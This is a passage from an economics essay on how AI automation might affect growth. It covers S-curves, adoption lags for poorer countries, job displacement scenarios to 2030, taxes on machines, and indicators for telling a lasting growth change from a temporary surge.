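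If only the automated share follows an S-curve, growth can rise to a plateau and stay there. Latham-Proença makes this assumption. He starts from ordinary growth of 2 percent and takes Korinek and Suh's 18 percent as the growth rate under full automation. With u as the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over, and 5 percent depreciation, growth in percent a year is

growth = 7 × (23/7)^u − 5

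The 7 and the 23 are each a growth rate plus depreciation. Automating another tenth of the tasks multiplies growth plus depreciation by about 1.13, so later tasks add more percentage points to growth than earlier ones.

The table compares the two S-curves over 20 years. It shows only the growth that automation adds, and uses continuously compounded rates, which put the peak at 19 percent instead of 21.

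| Year | Progress along the S-curve | Growth added if log output follows it | Growth added if the automated share follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 15% | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 19 | 6 |
| 15 | 85% | 11 | 12 |
| 20 | 100% | 3 | 16 |
| 25 | 100% | 0 | 16 |

By year 20, output has grown tenfold in the economy where output follows an S-curve, but only about fourfold in the one where automation does. The second economy catches up six years later and then keeps pulling ahead.

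The plateau depends on the assumption of full automation, under which output is proportional to capital. Latham-Proença also applies his formula to lower automation ceilings. If machines do 75 percent of today's human tasks, growth reaches 12.1 percent a year, and at 50 percent it reaches 7.7 percent. He warns that these are growth rates at the end of the wave, not in the long run. As long as people do some necessary tasks, returns to capital diminish, and the high growth may not last.

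In his own task model, it would not last unless something else kept raising productivity faster. If capital has a weight of 0.35 before the wave, a ceiling of 75 percent raises that weight to 0.84, and a ceiling of 50 percent to 0.68. If automation then stops, saving stays constant, and the number of workers and their productivity together grow by 2 percent a year, the Solow model gives the following path.

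| Automation ceiling | Growth when the wave ends | 25 years later | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.1% a year | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 3.0% |

So if automation follows an S-curve with a ceiling below 100 percent, output eventually follows a stretched S-curve whose second half takes generations. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1. Tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than this, in which case growth would fade sooner.

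Growth could also drop as soon as the wave of automation ends, because part of output growth during the wave comes directly from moving tasks from scarce workers to abundant machines. This part is largest when automation is fastest and disappears when automation stops, so even full automation could produce a hump in growth before the plateau. The exact equations in Latham-Proença's appendix include this part, but his formula leaves it out for simplicity.

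### Countries that automate later

Japan and China could catch up because other countries had gone first. If the leading economies automate quickly, all other countries become followers again. Latham-Proença's model was built for this case. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the Coefficient Giving post published with the model, gives several reasons to expect poor countries to automate later. Rich countries do more of the desk work that AI can automate first. Poor countries pay higher interest on expensive machines and often lack reliable power and skilled managers. Their low wages also make machines less attractive.

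In the post's example, a robot that costs 50,000 dollars a year replaces one worker. In Seattle the worker costs 65,000 dollars, so the robot saves money. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs 2,000 dollars, so it loses 48,000. The adoption lag, the number of years by which one economy's automation trails that of the leaders, is then

lag = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

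The wage in Seattle is about 32 times the wage in Lilongwe. If machine costs halve every three years, machines become cheaper than workers in Lilongwe 15 years after they do in Seattle. If the worker in Lilongwe gets only a third as much done, for example because of poorer equipment, the same work costs only about 11 times as much in Seattle, and the lag is about 10 years.

We can check this figure against history. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They used the shape of each technology's diffusion curve to estimate when it arrived in a country, and the curve's height to estimate how intensively the country used it. On average a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention, but the lag fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for personal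 computers and 6 for the internet.

These lags are measured from invention, and rich countries have them too. Latham-Proença therefore compares fast and slow adopters, which were about 6 years apart for the internet and personal computers and 8 for mobile phones. Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri found that the average country outside the West used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and that this gap has widened over time even as arrival lags have converged. Together the two trends account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Latham-Proença adds a few years for less intensive use, which gives a central estimate of 10 years for the lag.

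A lag's effect on income can be measured by comparing a developing economy that gets the boost from automation immediately with the same economy getting it ten years later. The boost rises over 15 years to 16 percentage points, raising growth from 2 to 18 percent. The ratio between the two incomes depends only on the extra growth in the early case over the past ten years. Once the boost has been at its full height for ten years, the ratio is e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95.

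The table shows how the gap develops. For comparison, it also includes a temporary boost, which is the tenfold gain over 20 years from the S-curve in output.

| Year | Gap with a lasting boost | Gap with a temporary boost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 4.95 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 4.95 | 1.0 |

Both the temporary and the lasting boost open a roughly fivefold gap between the early and late adopter. If the boost is temporary, the gap then closes because the late adopter is still surging after the early adopter's surge has ended. If the boost is lasting, the gap remains because both economies end up growing at the same rate.

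The late adopter still gets much richer. With the lasting boost, its income after 25 years is 2.8 times what it would have been without automation, while the early adopter's is almost 14 times. The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. With a 5-year lag, the early adopter's income would be 2.2 times the late adopter's, and with a 20-year lag it would eventually be 25 times. With a 10-year lag and an automation ceiling of 50 percent, it would be 1.8 times.

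### Four ways the gap could develop

Latham-Proença stops his calculation after 25 years and describes four continuations. The table's two columns show two of them, which he calls the plateau and the fade. In the plateau, growth stays high everywhere and the gap stays at about five times. In the fade, the boost is temporary and the gap closes, but people in the late-adopting country have still lived through decades of lower income.

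In the third continuation, the singularity, growth keeps accelerating and the gap keeps widening. In the earlier example, an economy's growth starts at 10 percent and its output becomes infinite after 40 years. A country following the same path ten years behind would have a fifth of the leader's output after 20 years, a sixteenth after 30 and less than an eightieth after 35.

The fourth is convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster than the richest ones while growth remains high everywhere. This would be East Asia's experience on a larger scale. Latham-Proença thinks convergence would require growth to come from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which have owners and prices and take time to ship. The Coefficient Giving post recommends aiming for this outcome without counting on it.

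Even the plateau and the fade may well be too optimistic, since both assume that followers eventually receive the whole boost. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the post, objected that many countries never completed earlier technological transitions. The few that did catch up used low wages to break into export industries and reinvested the earnings, and automation may close off that route. Latham-Proença concedes that assuming full catch-up is probably too optimistic. Comin and Mestieri's finding on intensity of use supports the objection. If a temporary surge raised the leader's income tenfold but a follower's only 3.2-fold, the follower would remain 3.2 times poorer after the surge than if it had received the full boost.

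Nelson and Phelps also rejected the assumption of a fixed lag, and the alternatives give quite different results. Suppose their equation and the logistic one apply to output, with the values of c used earlier, and a follower that would grow at 2 percent on its own faces a leader growing at 18 percent. In the Nelson–Phelps form, the follower ends up growing at 18 percent too, with a ninth of the leader's output. In the logistic form, it can't grow faster than 10 percent, so it falls further behind every year until the leader slows down.

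## What happens when decades of change arrive in a few years

Countries that automate early would get rich sooner, but their people would have less time to adjust. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy notes that ten years of growth at 20 percent a year amounts to about 90 years of progress at 2 percent. Income per person ends up roughly six times as high in both cases, but at the faster rate everyone in the middle of a career would go through all of the upheaval that three generations would otherwise share.

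### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that when AI systems can do as much research as humans do, the amount they can do will still be growing at least 25-fold a year. Economic output could take much longer to respond, but governments have to deal with a new weapon or medicine as soon as it works.

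If the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the first Moon landing would have come less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

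This replay exaggerates the problem a little, because it speeds up the people along with the technology. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. In their other, more accurate version, inventions arrive at the historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth of the time to understand each invention, argue about it and pass laws.

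Institutions with fixed calendars would fall furthest behind. A four-year presidential term would span forty years' worth of new technology, and a child's twelve years at school would span 120. Societies usually learn by trying something, seeing what goes wrong over several decades and correcting it, and they would no longer have time to do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to control new weapons, how to stop whoever controls the best AI from seizing power, and what rights to give digital minds. They expect AI advisers to help, but think some steps, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the rapid change begins.

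Slow institutions would also slow the change itself. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, notes that electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power and that automatic telephone switchboards took almost a century to replace operators. Rinehart argues that explosive growth would require firms to switch to new methods immediately and data centres to be built without waiting for permits. Such delays are a good reason to expect jobs and output to change more gradually than technology. They are much less reassuring about weapons, which can do great harm without wide adoption.

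### How fast an occupation can shrink

Suppose an occupation eventually needs only half as many workers. Employment falls by 2.3 percent a year if this takes 30 years, and by 13 percent a year if it takes five. Suppose also the workers are evenly spread between the ages of 20 and 60, so one in forty of the original workforce retires each year. The table shows what happens to every 100 workers.

| Years until employment halves | Yearly decline | Workers who retire | Workers who must leave in mid-career |
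|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 12 or 13 | 37 or 38 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 50 | none |
| 30 | 2.3% | 75 | none, and employers hire 25 newcomers |

If the occupation shrinks over 30 years, young people can see the decline and train for something else, and nobody has to lose a job. If it shrinks to the same size over five years, more than a third of the workers have to find other work.

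Faster change would probably also keep people unemployed for longer, since many people with the same skills would be applying for the same openings. If 37 or 38 of the original 100 workers lose their jobs over five years, between seven and eight lose them each year. With the normal search time of about three months, about two of the 100 would be unemployed at any moment. If each search took eight months, five would be.

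### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues have estimated these effects for the whole American workforce. An earlier section used their three scenarios for the gain in output, but they also cover jobs and wages. The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios in September 2026. It is part of Anthropic, which develops and sells the AI system Claude and so has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. Some of the inputs come from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude.

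The model divides workers into knowledge workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs, and everyone else. Knowledge workers make up 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. As AI takes over some of this work, employers need fewer of them. As the economy grows richer, demand rises for builders, drivers and carers, so the other group grows. Workers who switch groups have to search for a job, which is harder than searching in the same line of work. In normal times, 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who find a job find it in the other group.

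The scenarios differ in how much AI can do and how disruptive it is. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its work without a person, one new human task appears for every two that AI automates, and changing occupations is as easy as in the past. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work alone, no new tasks appear, and searching for a job in the other group is about a quarter as effective. The substantial scenario lies between these two. The table gives the results for the start of 2030.

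| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
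| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Even in the substantial scenario, labour's share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, the number of knowledge workers with jobs falls by 21.5 percent in three and a half years, or 6.7 percent a year, a rate that would halve an occupation in ten years. Total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger. The whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping knowledge workers' income at its level without AI would require transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, around what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. No country has made transfers of that size in response to new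 technology.

Knowledge workers face either lower wages or unemployment, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the standard version, half of the gap between the actual wage and the one that would clear the market closes each year. If wages adjusted immediately, knowledge workers' pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, their pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

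The model probably understates the harm to individuals. In the model, a knowledge worker who switches to the other group immediately earns the same as everyone else there, but studies find that displaced workers earn 10 to 20 percent less when they find a new job. The model also leaves out recessions, so people who lose their income don't put others out of work by cutting their spending. But it also leaves out factors that could reduce the harm, including demand from the construction of data centres, any policy response, and political obstacles such as the opposition to data centres that Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions.

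Economists who reviewed the model raised further doubts, some of which appear in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version for the public. Some questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. This disagreement is a reason to treat the results as conditional. They show roughly how much unemployment would rise if AI spread as fast and changing occupation were as hard as the model assumes.

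The scenarios stop in 2030, but their assumptions suggest that growth of 15 percent would not last long without robots. The share of tasks that AI could affect and its actual use both follow S-curves, and in the extreme scenario 2030 falls near the steepest part. If the same curves continued, AI would spread to another 12 percent of human tasks during 2030, 9 percent in 2031, 5 percent in 2032 and 3 percent in 2033, as the remaining knowledge work ran out. Most of the extra growth would then fade during the 2030s. Capable robots, which the scenarios leave out, could prolong the growth by extending automation to physical work.

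### When machines are in short supply

Workers' share of the gain depends heavily on how quickly people can build machines. Korinek and colleagues measure this with the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. They set it at 3 but also try other values. The table shows the extreme scenario in 2030.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Yearly return on capital |
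|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 6.5% |

AI spreads equally fast in all three rows. If capital is scarce, firms that want to automate compete for the same chips and power stations, and their owners can charge more. Workers then lose tasks to machines without getting much more equipment for the tasks they keep. If people can build as much capital as firms want, its price stays low and the gain goes to wages.

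In the long run people can always build more machines, so in this model workers eventually receive the gain from higher productivity, but they may not receive it within a few years. This is another reason the speed of automation matters apart from its size, because the same automation spread over 30 years would leave time for construction to keep up.

### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious test of this idea. Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that English manufacturers were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared growth in Britain's output per worker with growth in real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living.

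| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen's explanation resembles the case of scarce capital. New machinery raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. In Allen's model, savings come from property owners, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages then rose along with productivity.

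Newer data cast doubt on part of this account. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 38 percent and reports that Allen's wage series rose by 18 percent. The larger disagreement is about labour's share of income, which fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860 in Allen's figures but rose to 60 percent in Crafts's.

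The difference arises because cloth was getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. A worker cares how much bread a day's wage buys, while a mill owner cares how much cloth must be sold to pay it. So a wage that bought the worker only a little more could still take more cloth to pay. On Crafts's figures, profits did grow as a share of income, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts seems to have the better evidence on labour's share, because only the newer data include the prices needed to calculate it properly. A smaller lag in living standards remains, though two other recent wage series show gains of 35 and 46.5 percent by 1840, which would remove most or all of it. Population growth also held wages down. Crafts estimates that such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

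The period is also a poor test of what happens when change is compressed. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, so Britain had slow growth with slow wage growth rather than a boom whose gains went to a few. Automation could bring a shorter pause in wage growth, since high returns would attract investment quickly. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. But even a ten-year pause would last a quarter of a working life. Wages caught up in Britain partly because the new machines still needed people to work with them. If machines could do nearly everything, more capital might not raise wages at all.

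### Taxing machines to gain time

If the speed of change causes much of the harm, a government might try to spread automation over more years. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate how much it would have been worth slowing the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as welding and data entry, from 1985 on. They estimate that 2.7 percent of the workers in automated jobs moved to other work each year, and assume that another 2 percent retired and that the new workers who replaced them started in other kinds of work. At those rates, half of the workers leave in about fifteen years. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovered only by 2025.

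The best policy in the model is to tax automation technology at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, then gradually phase the tax out. With this policy, these workers would have lost nothing or gained slightly, instead of losing 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime wellbeing.

A tax on machines works better than slower invention. If a machine does an hour's work for 20 dollars, a worker who competes with it can't earn more than 20 dollars an hour. A 10 percent tax raises the machine's cost to 22 dollars, so the worker can earn 22. The government collects the extra 2 dollars and can give it to households. If engineers had instead built a worse machine that cost 22 dollars to run, the worker could also earn 22, but the extra 2 dollars would go on electricity and parts. Lehr and Restrepo accordingly find that slower technological progress would have brought no overall benefit in the United States,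 even without a tax.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the same reasoning to trade. Colombia began to cut its tariffs in 1990, and they fell by 37.5 percent in two years. Workers left the formerly protected industries at a rate of about 3 percent a year. They calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. Such a rapid cut would have made sense only if workers had left at 20 percent a year.

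In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) reach a similar conclusion about robots. In their model, people choose between routine and other work before they start their careers and can't switch later. The government can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are, so it can't send money directly to routine workers. A tax on robots helps them indirectly by raising routine wages relative to other wages. In the 2020 version of the paper, the best tax is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero once the workers who had already chosen their occupations have retired.

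Governments would find it hard to keep to this schedule. The tax has to end so that young people have a reason to train for other work, but when it is due to end, there will be a new group of routine workers whom the government would like to help. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government ends the tax as promised.

Taxes of this size could do little against a very fast surge. If the cost of machines halves every three years, as in Latham-Proença's example, a 10 percent tax offsets only five months of falling costs. Stretching a five-year change over 30 years would require far higher taxes or direct limits on machine use, at a much greater cost.

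In the extreme scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 44.4 trillion dollars at 2025 prices, and knowledge workers lose about 4 trillion dollars of income. Delaying the whole course of AI by one year would lower that GDP by about 5.6 trillion dollars and spare the workers only part of their loss, so it would be cheaper to let automation proceed and compensate them.

That comparison assumes that workers are actually compensated. Lehr and Restrepo cite a study of the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme's payments rose by less than a cent for every dollar of income that workers lost. Delay may therefore be the better choice if workers would otherwise go uncompensated. The tax models also include only incomes. If extra time helped governments avoid one of the irreversible mistakes that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, it could be worth far more than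 the lost output.

The loss from a delay also depends on whether the fast growth lasts. An economy that starts a temporary surge one year late eventually catches up with where it would have been, so its total loss equals one year of the final gain. If growth continues at 18 percent, the economy stays a year behind, and its output in every later year is about 15 percent lower than it would have been without the delay.

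### When a surge ends

According to Clancy, one of Besiroglu's arguments implies a temporary period of explosive growth, perhaps lasting decades, before human bottlenecks return. If growth then slowed, people would have to adjust a second time. Hardly anyone has studied this second adjustment, but we can roughly estimate its size with simple arithmetic.

A fast-growing economy spends much of its income on building. On a balanced growth path, the amount follows from the growth rate:

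investment as a share of output = (growth + depreciation) × ratio of capital to output

Korinek and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 5 percent and a capital stock worth about 3.5 years of output. Investment is then 24.5 percent of output at 2 percent growth and 52.5 percent at 10 percent growth. Suppose growth falls from 10 to 2 percent in equal yearly steps, starting from an output of 100 and investment of 52.5.

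| Years for growth to fall | Output at the end | Investment at the end | Average yearly fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 26.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 129 | 31.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 172 | 42.2 | 2.2% |

Output keeps rising in all three cases, but the industries that make machines and build power stations shrink. They lose half of their business if growth falls over two years. If the fall takes ten years, they shrink by 2.2 percent a year, which retirements could absorb. A surge is therefore easier to bear if it ends slowly, just as it is if it begins slowly.

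Investment might fall less than this, and it would not fall at all if people kept saving the same share of output, as in the Solow model. The sharp fall happens if investors stop building when they see that demand will not grow as they had expected. They would have years of warning if diminishing returns alone slowed growth, but not if automation ended suddenly, for example because of a new law.

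Some people would have to change occupation twice. The surge would draw workers into construction. A programmer who lost a job at 35 might retrain as an electrician, wire data centres, and be looking for work again at 45. Some of the new jobs would remain, since someone has to maintain and replace what the surge built, but an occupation that grew because of the surge could easily end up with more workers than jobs.

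Debts taken on during fast growth would also cause trouble if growth slowed, even if lenders and borrowers had acted sensibly on the growth they saw around them. Suppose a city owes twice its yearly income at a fixed interest rate of 8 percent and borrows to pay the interest. If its income grows by 10 percent a year, it will owe 1.7 times its income after ten years. If its income grows by only 2 percent a year, it will owe 3.5 times its income.

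Pensions involve the same risk over a longer period. A government that expects 10 percent annual growth might promise pensions that will cost 10 percent of national income in ten years. If growth falls to 2 percent right after the promise, the same pensions will cost 21 percent. People would still be richer than before the surge, but many would be poorer than they had planned, and some would have retired or borrowed because of those plans.

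### Adjustment without an end

With lasting growth, people would avoid this second shock but would never finish adjusting to the first. At 18 percent a year, output grows about 750-fold over a forty-year career, compared with just over twofold at 2 percent. Few skills would stay valuable for that long, except in work that people wanted other people to do. Someone starting work after a ten-year surge could choose a career in a fairly settled economy, whereas with lasting growth each new generation might face as much change as the one before.

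Retraining, longer unemployment benefits and a tax on machines that disappears after a few decades suit a change that will end. The tax can fall to zero because later workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. If machines kept taking over new kinds of work, there would always be people who had trained for jobs that were about to disappear. Permanent arrangements, such as giving everyone an ownership share in capital, would then make more sense, and they would become easier to afford as output grew.

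A few measures would work whether high growth lasts or stops. If a pension is a fixed share of national income rather than a fixed sum, it rises with growth and doesn't become unaffordable when growth stops. In the extreme scenario, the economy would be a third larger than without AI, but a tax on wages would raise no more money. A pension system funded by taxes on profits as well as wages would receive part of the gain.

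## Telling a lasting change from a temporary surge

A government in a boom would like to know whether the growth will last before it promises pensions or designs a tax on machines. It can't tell from early growth figures, because a step change, a temporary surge and an acceleration may all start the same way. Jones and Tonetti simulated growth paths that end differently but stay indistinguishable for 75 years, and the same problem arises over shorter periods.

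Three invented economies each grow by 3 percent in year 1, 4 percent in year 2 and so on, up to 12 percent in year 10. After that, growth stays at 12 percent in the first economy. In the second, it falls by one percentage point a year until it is back at 2 percent. In the third, it keeps rising by one percentage point a year. Output is measured in multiples of its starting level.

| Year | Growth, step change | Growth, surge | Growth, acceleration | Output, step change | Output, surge | Output, acceleration |
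|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 12% | 10% | 14% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 12% | 7% | 17% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 22% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 30 | 12% | 2% | 32% | 20 | 4.7 | 116 |

Even in year 12, growth on neighbouring paths differs by only two percentage points, and an ordinary recession or recovery can move growth by that much. Early estimates are also rough. Statisticians first put American growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent and later revised it to 2.2 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Someone watching only GDP would probably have to wait until year 13 or 14 to be fairly sure which path the economy was on.

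### Signs other than growth

The models also make other predictions, some of which diverge sooner. In the next table, the step change comes from machines doing all production, the surge from automation that stops while people still do some necessary tasks, and the acceleration from automating research as well as production.

| Sign | Step change | Surge | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Rises to nearly 100% | Rises, then stops or falls | Rises to nearly 100% |
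| Share of spending on tasks people do | Falls towards zero | Falls, then stops or rises | Falls towards zero |
| Return on capital | Rises and stays high | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Productivity growth, apart from investment | May be zero once automation is complete | High, then back to normal | Keeps rising |
| Long-term compared with short-term interest rates | Higher | Lower | Much higher |

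In a simple task model, capital's share of income and the share of spending on human tasks always add up to 100 percent, so either can be calculated from the other. Capital's share can rise on all three paths while automation spreads. A fall is more informative, because Baumol's effect lowers machines' share once firms run out of tasks to automate. Aghion and colleagues observe this pattern in farming and manufacturing, whose share of GDP declined as their productivity rose quickly. During an automation boom, a growing share of spending on care, teaching and repairs would therefore suggest that the boom was running into weak links.

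Capital's share in the official statistics is a less exact guide. It includes rents on land and the profits of firms with little competition, and it rises when chips are scarce and their owners can charge more. A breakdown of spending by industry would help separate these causes from automation.

The return on capital stays constant in an economy where output is proportional to capital, but falls as machines multiply if people still do necessary work. The fall may be very slow, however. In the earlier example of people who double their saving, the return before depreciation drops from 22 to 16 percent in ten years if capital's weight, α, is one third. If α is 0.9, as it might be after extensive automation, the return drops only from 60 to 56 percent. Profits vary by more than that for other reasons, so the return on capital would be least useful for identifying a temporary surge in economies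 where the surge could last longest.

Productivity growth excludes the contribution of added capital, so it helps distinguish automation from a mere increase in building. It is less useful for predicting how long growth will last. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, output grows by 18 percent a year with no productivity growth. During the wave of automation, productivity could grow quickly on any of the three paths.

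A better test is whether productivity growth continues after people have finished adopting the technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone who wanted electric light had it. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive, so their effects lasted longer. Applying this test may mean waiting decades for adoption to finish.

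### What interest rates could reveal

Interest rates depend on what people expect, so they could in principle separate the paths years in advance. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer them more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) put this argument into a formal model, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* cites as one reason to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

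real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption per person

where ρ is time preference and η is the curvature of utility, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, η is 1, population is constant, consumption grows in step with output, and everyone knows from the start which path the economy will follow. Lenders in year 0 would then ask for the following rates.

| Path | 10-year loan | 30-year loan |
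|---|---|---|
| Step change | 8% a year | 11% a year |
| Surge | 8% | 6% |
| Acceleration | 8% | 17% |

The ten-year interest rate is the same on every path because growth is the same for the first ten years. Only comparing it with the thirty-year rate shows what lenders expect after that.

Real lenders don't know what path growth will take, which makes interest rates a much weaker signal of the growth they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy in which long-term growth is expected to average about 7 percent a year but might turn out far lower. The interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, because people still want protection in case the boom never comes. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. Low rates on government bonds are therefore not strong evidence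 that investors expect ordinary growth.

High long-term interest rates would be ambiguous too. Heavy government borrowing or fear of a catastrophe could also cause them, since people who don't expect to live to spend their savings have little reason to save. And if investors share the general opinion that growth will stay normal, interest rates reflect that opinion but aren't independent evidence that it is right.

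### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing and AI was about to make economic growth rise rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that such a singularity was not near:

- Capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.
- Productivity growth is rising.
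- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from the official statistics.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of these in its Takeoff Tracker, a set of twelve indicators that it updates every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software in capital. The lab leaves out substitutability because economists have no timely and consistent estimates of it, and it has no regular source of data on growth that official statistics miss.

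The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise at first and then fall. It could rise because some machines may multiply before they do much to raise output. But once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital would probably produce more than it does now, and the ratio would fall. Korinek and Suh's figures support this, since capital in their automated economy is worth two years of output, compared with about three in the United States today.

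For each indicator, the lab's researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They simulate many ways the indicator could have moved since then and compare the actual value with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence.

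| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software compared with research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total productivity, in output per hour and in energy use; the ten-year real interest rate; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
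| Contradictory | None |

Five of the twelve indicators reached the 80th percentile of the simulations. About 2.4 would do so by chance if the simulations fairly represented an economy without a takeoff. But several indicators overlap, and the simulations assume that trends have been flat since 2010, so the method deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence of takeoff. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their upward trends, which began long before today's AI. It sees no decisive evidence of takeoff, which seems a fair reading.

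The tracker tests for a departure from ordinary growth, so most of its indicators would move in a temporary surge as well as in a lasting change. The ten-year interest rate, for instance, would be identical in the three invented economies at the start. The supply-chain measures are more informative about persistence because they track how much of the money spent on a product ends up with owners of capital, both at its maker and at all the suppliers. Suppose a server sells for 10,000 dollars. The maker pays 2,000 to its workers and 5,000 for parts, and the remaining 3,000 goes to the owners of its capital. If half of the 5,000 eventually goes to workers at the suppliers, the other 2,500 goes to owners of capital there, and capital's share along the whole chain is 55 percent.

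If capital's share along a supply chain reached 100 percent, machines would be making more machines without any human work, which is one of the conditions for capital accumulation alone to sustain growth. Capital's share along the electronics supply chain is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century. A sustained rise in these two figures would be better evidence of a lasting change than another year of strong GDP growth.

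### Why a building boom is not proof of automation

The most visible economic effect of AI so far is the construction of data centres. Wachter and Wachter collected figures on capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which do most of this building. The last column below compares each year's increase in spending with American GDP the year before.

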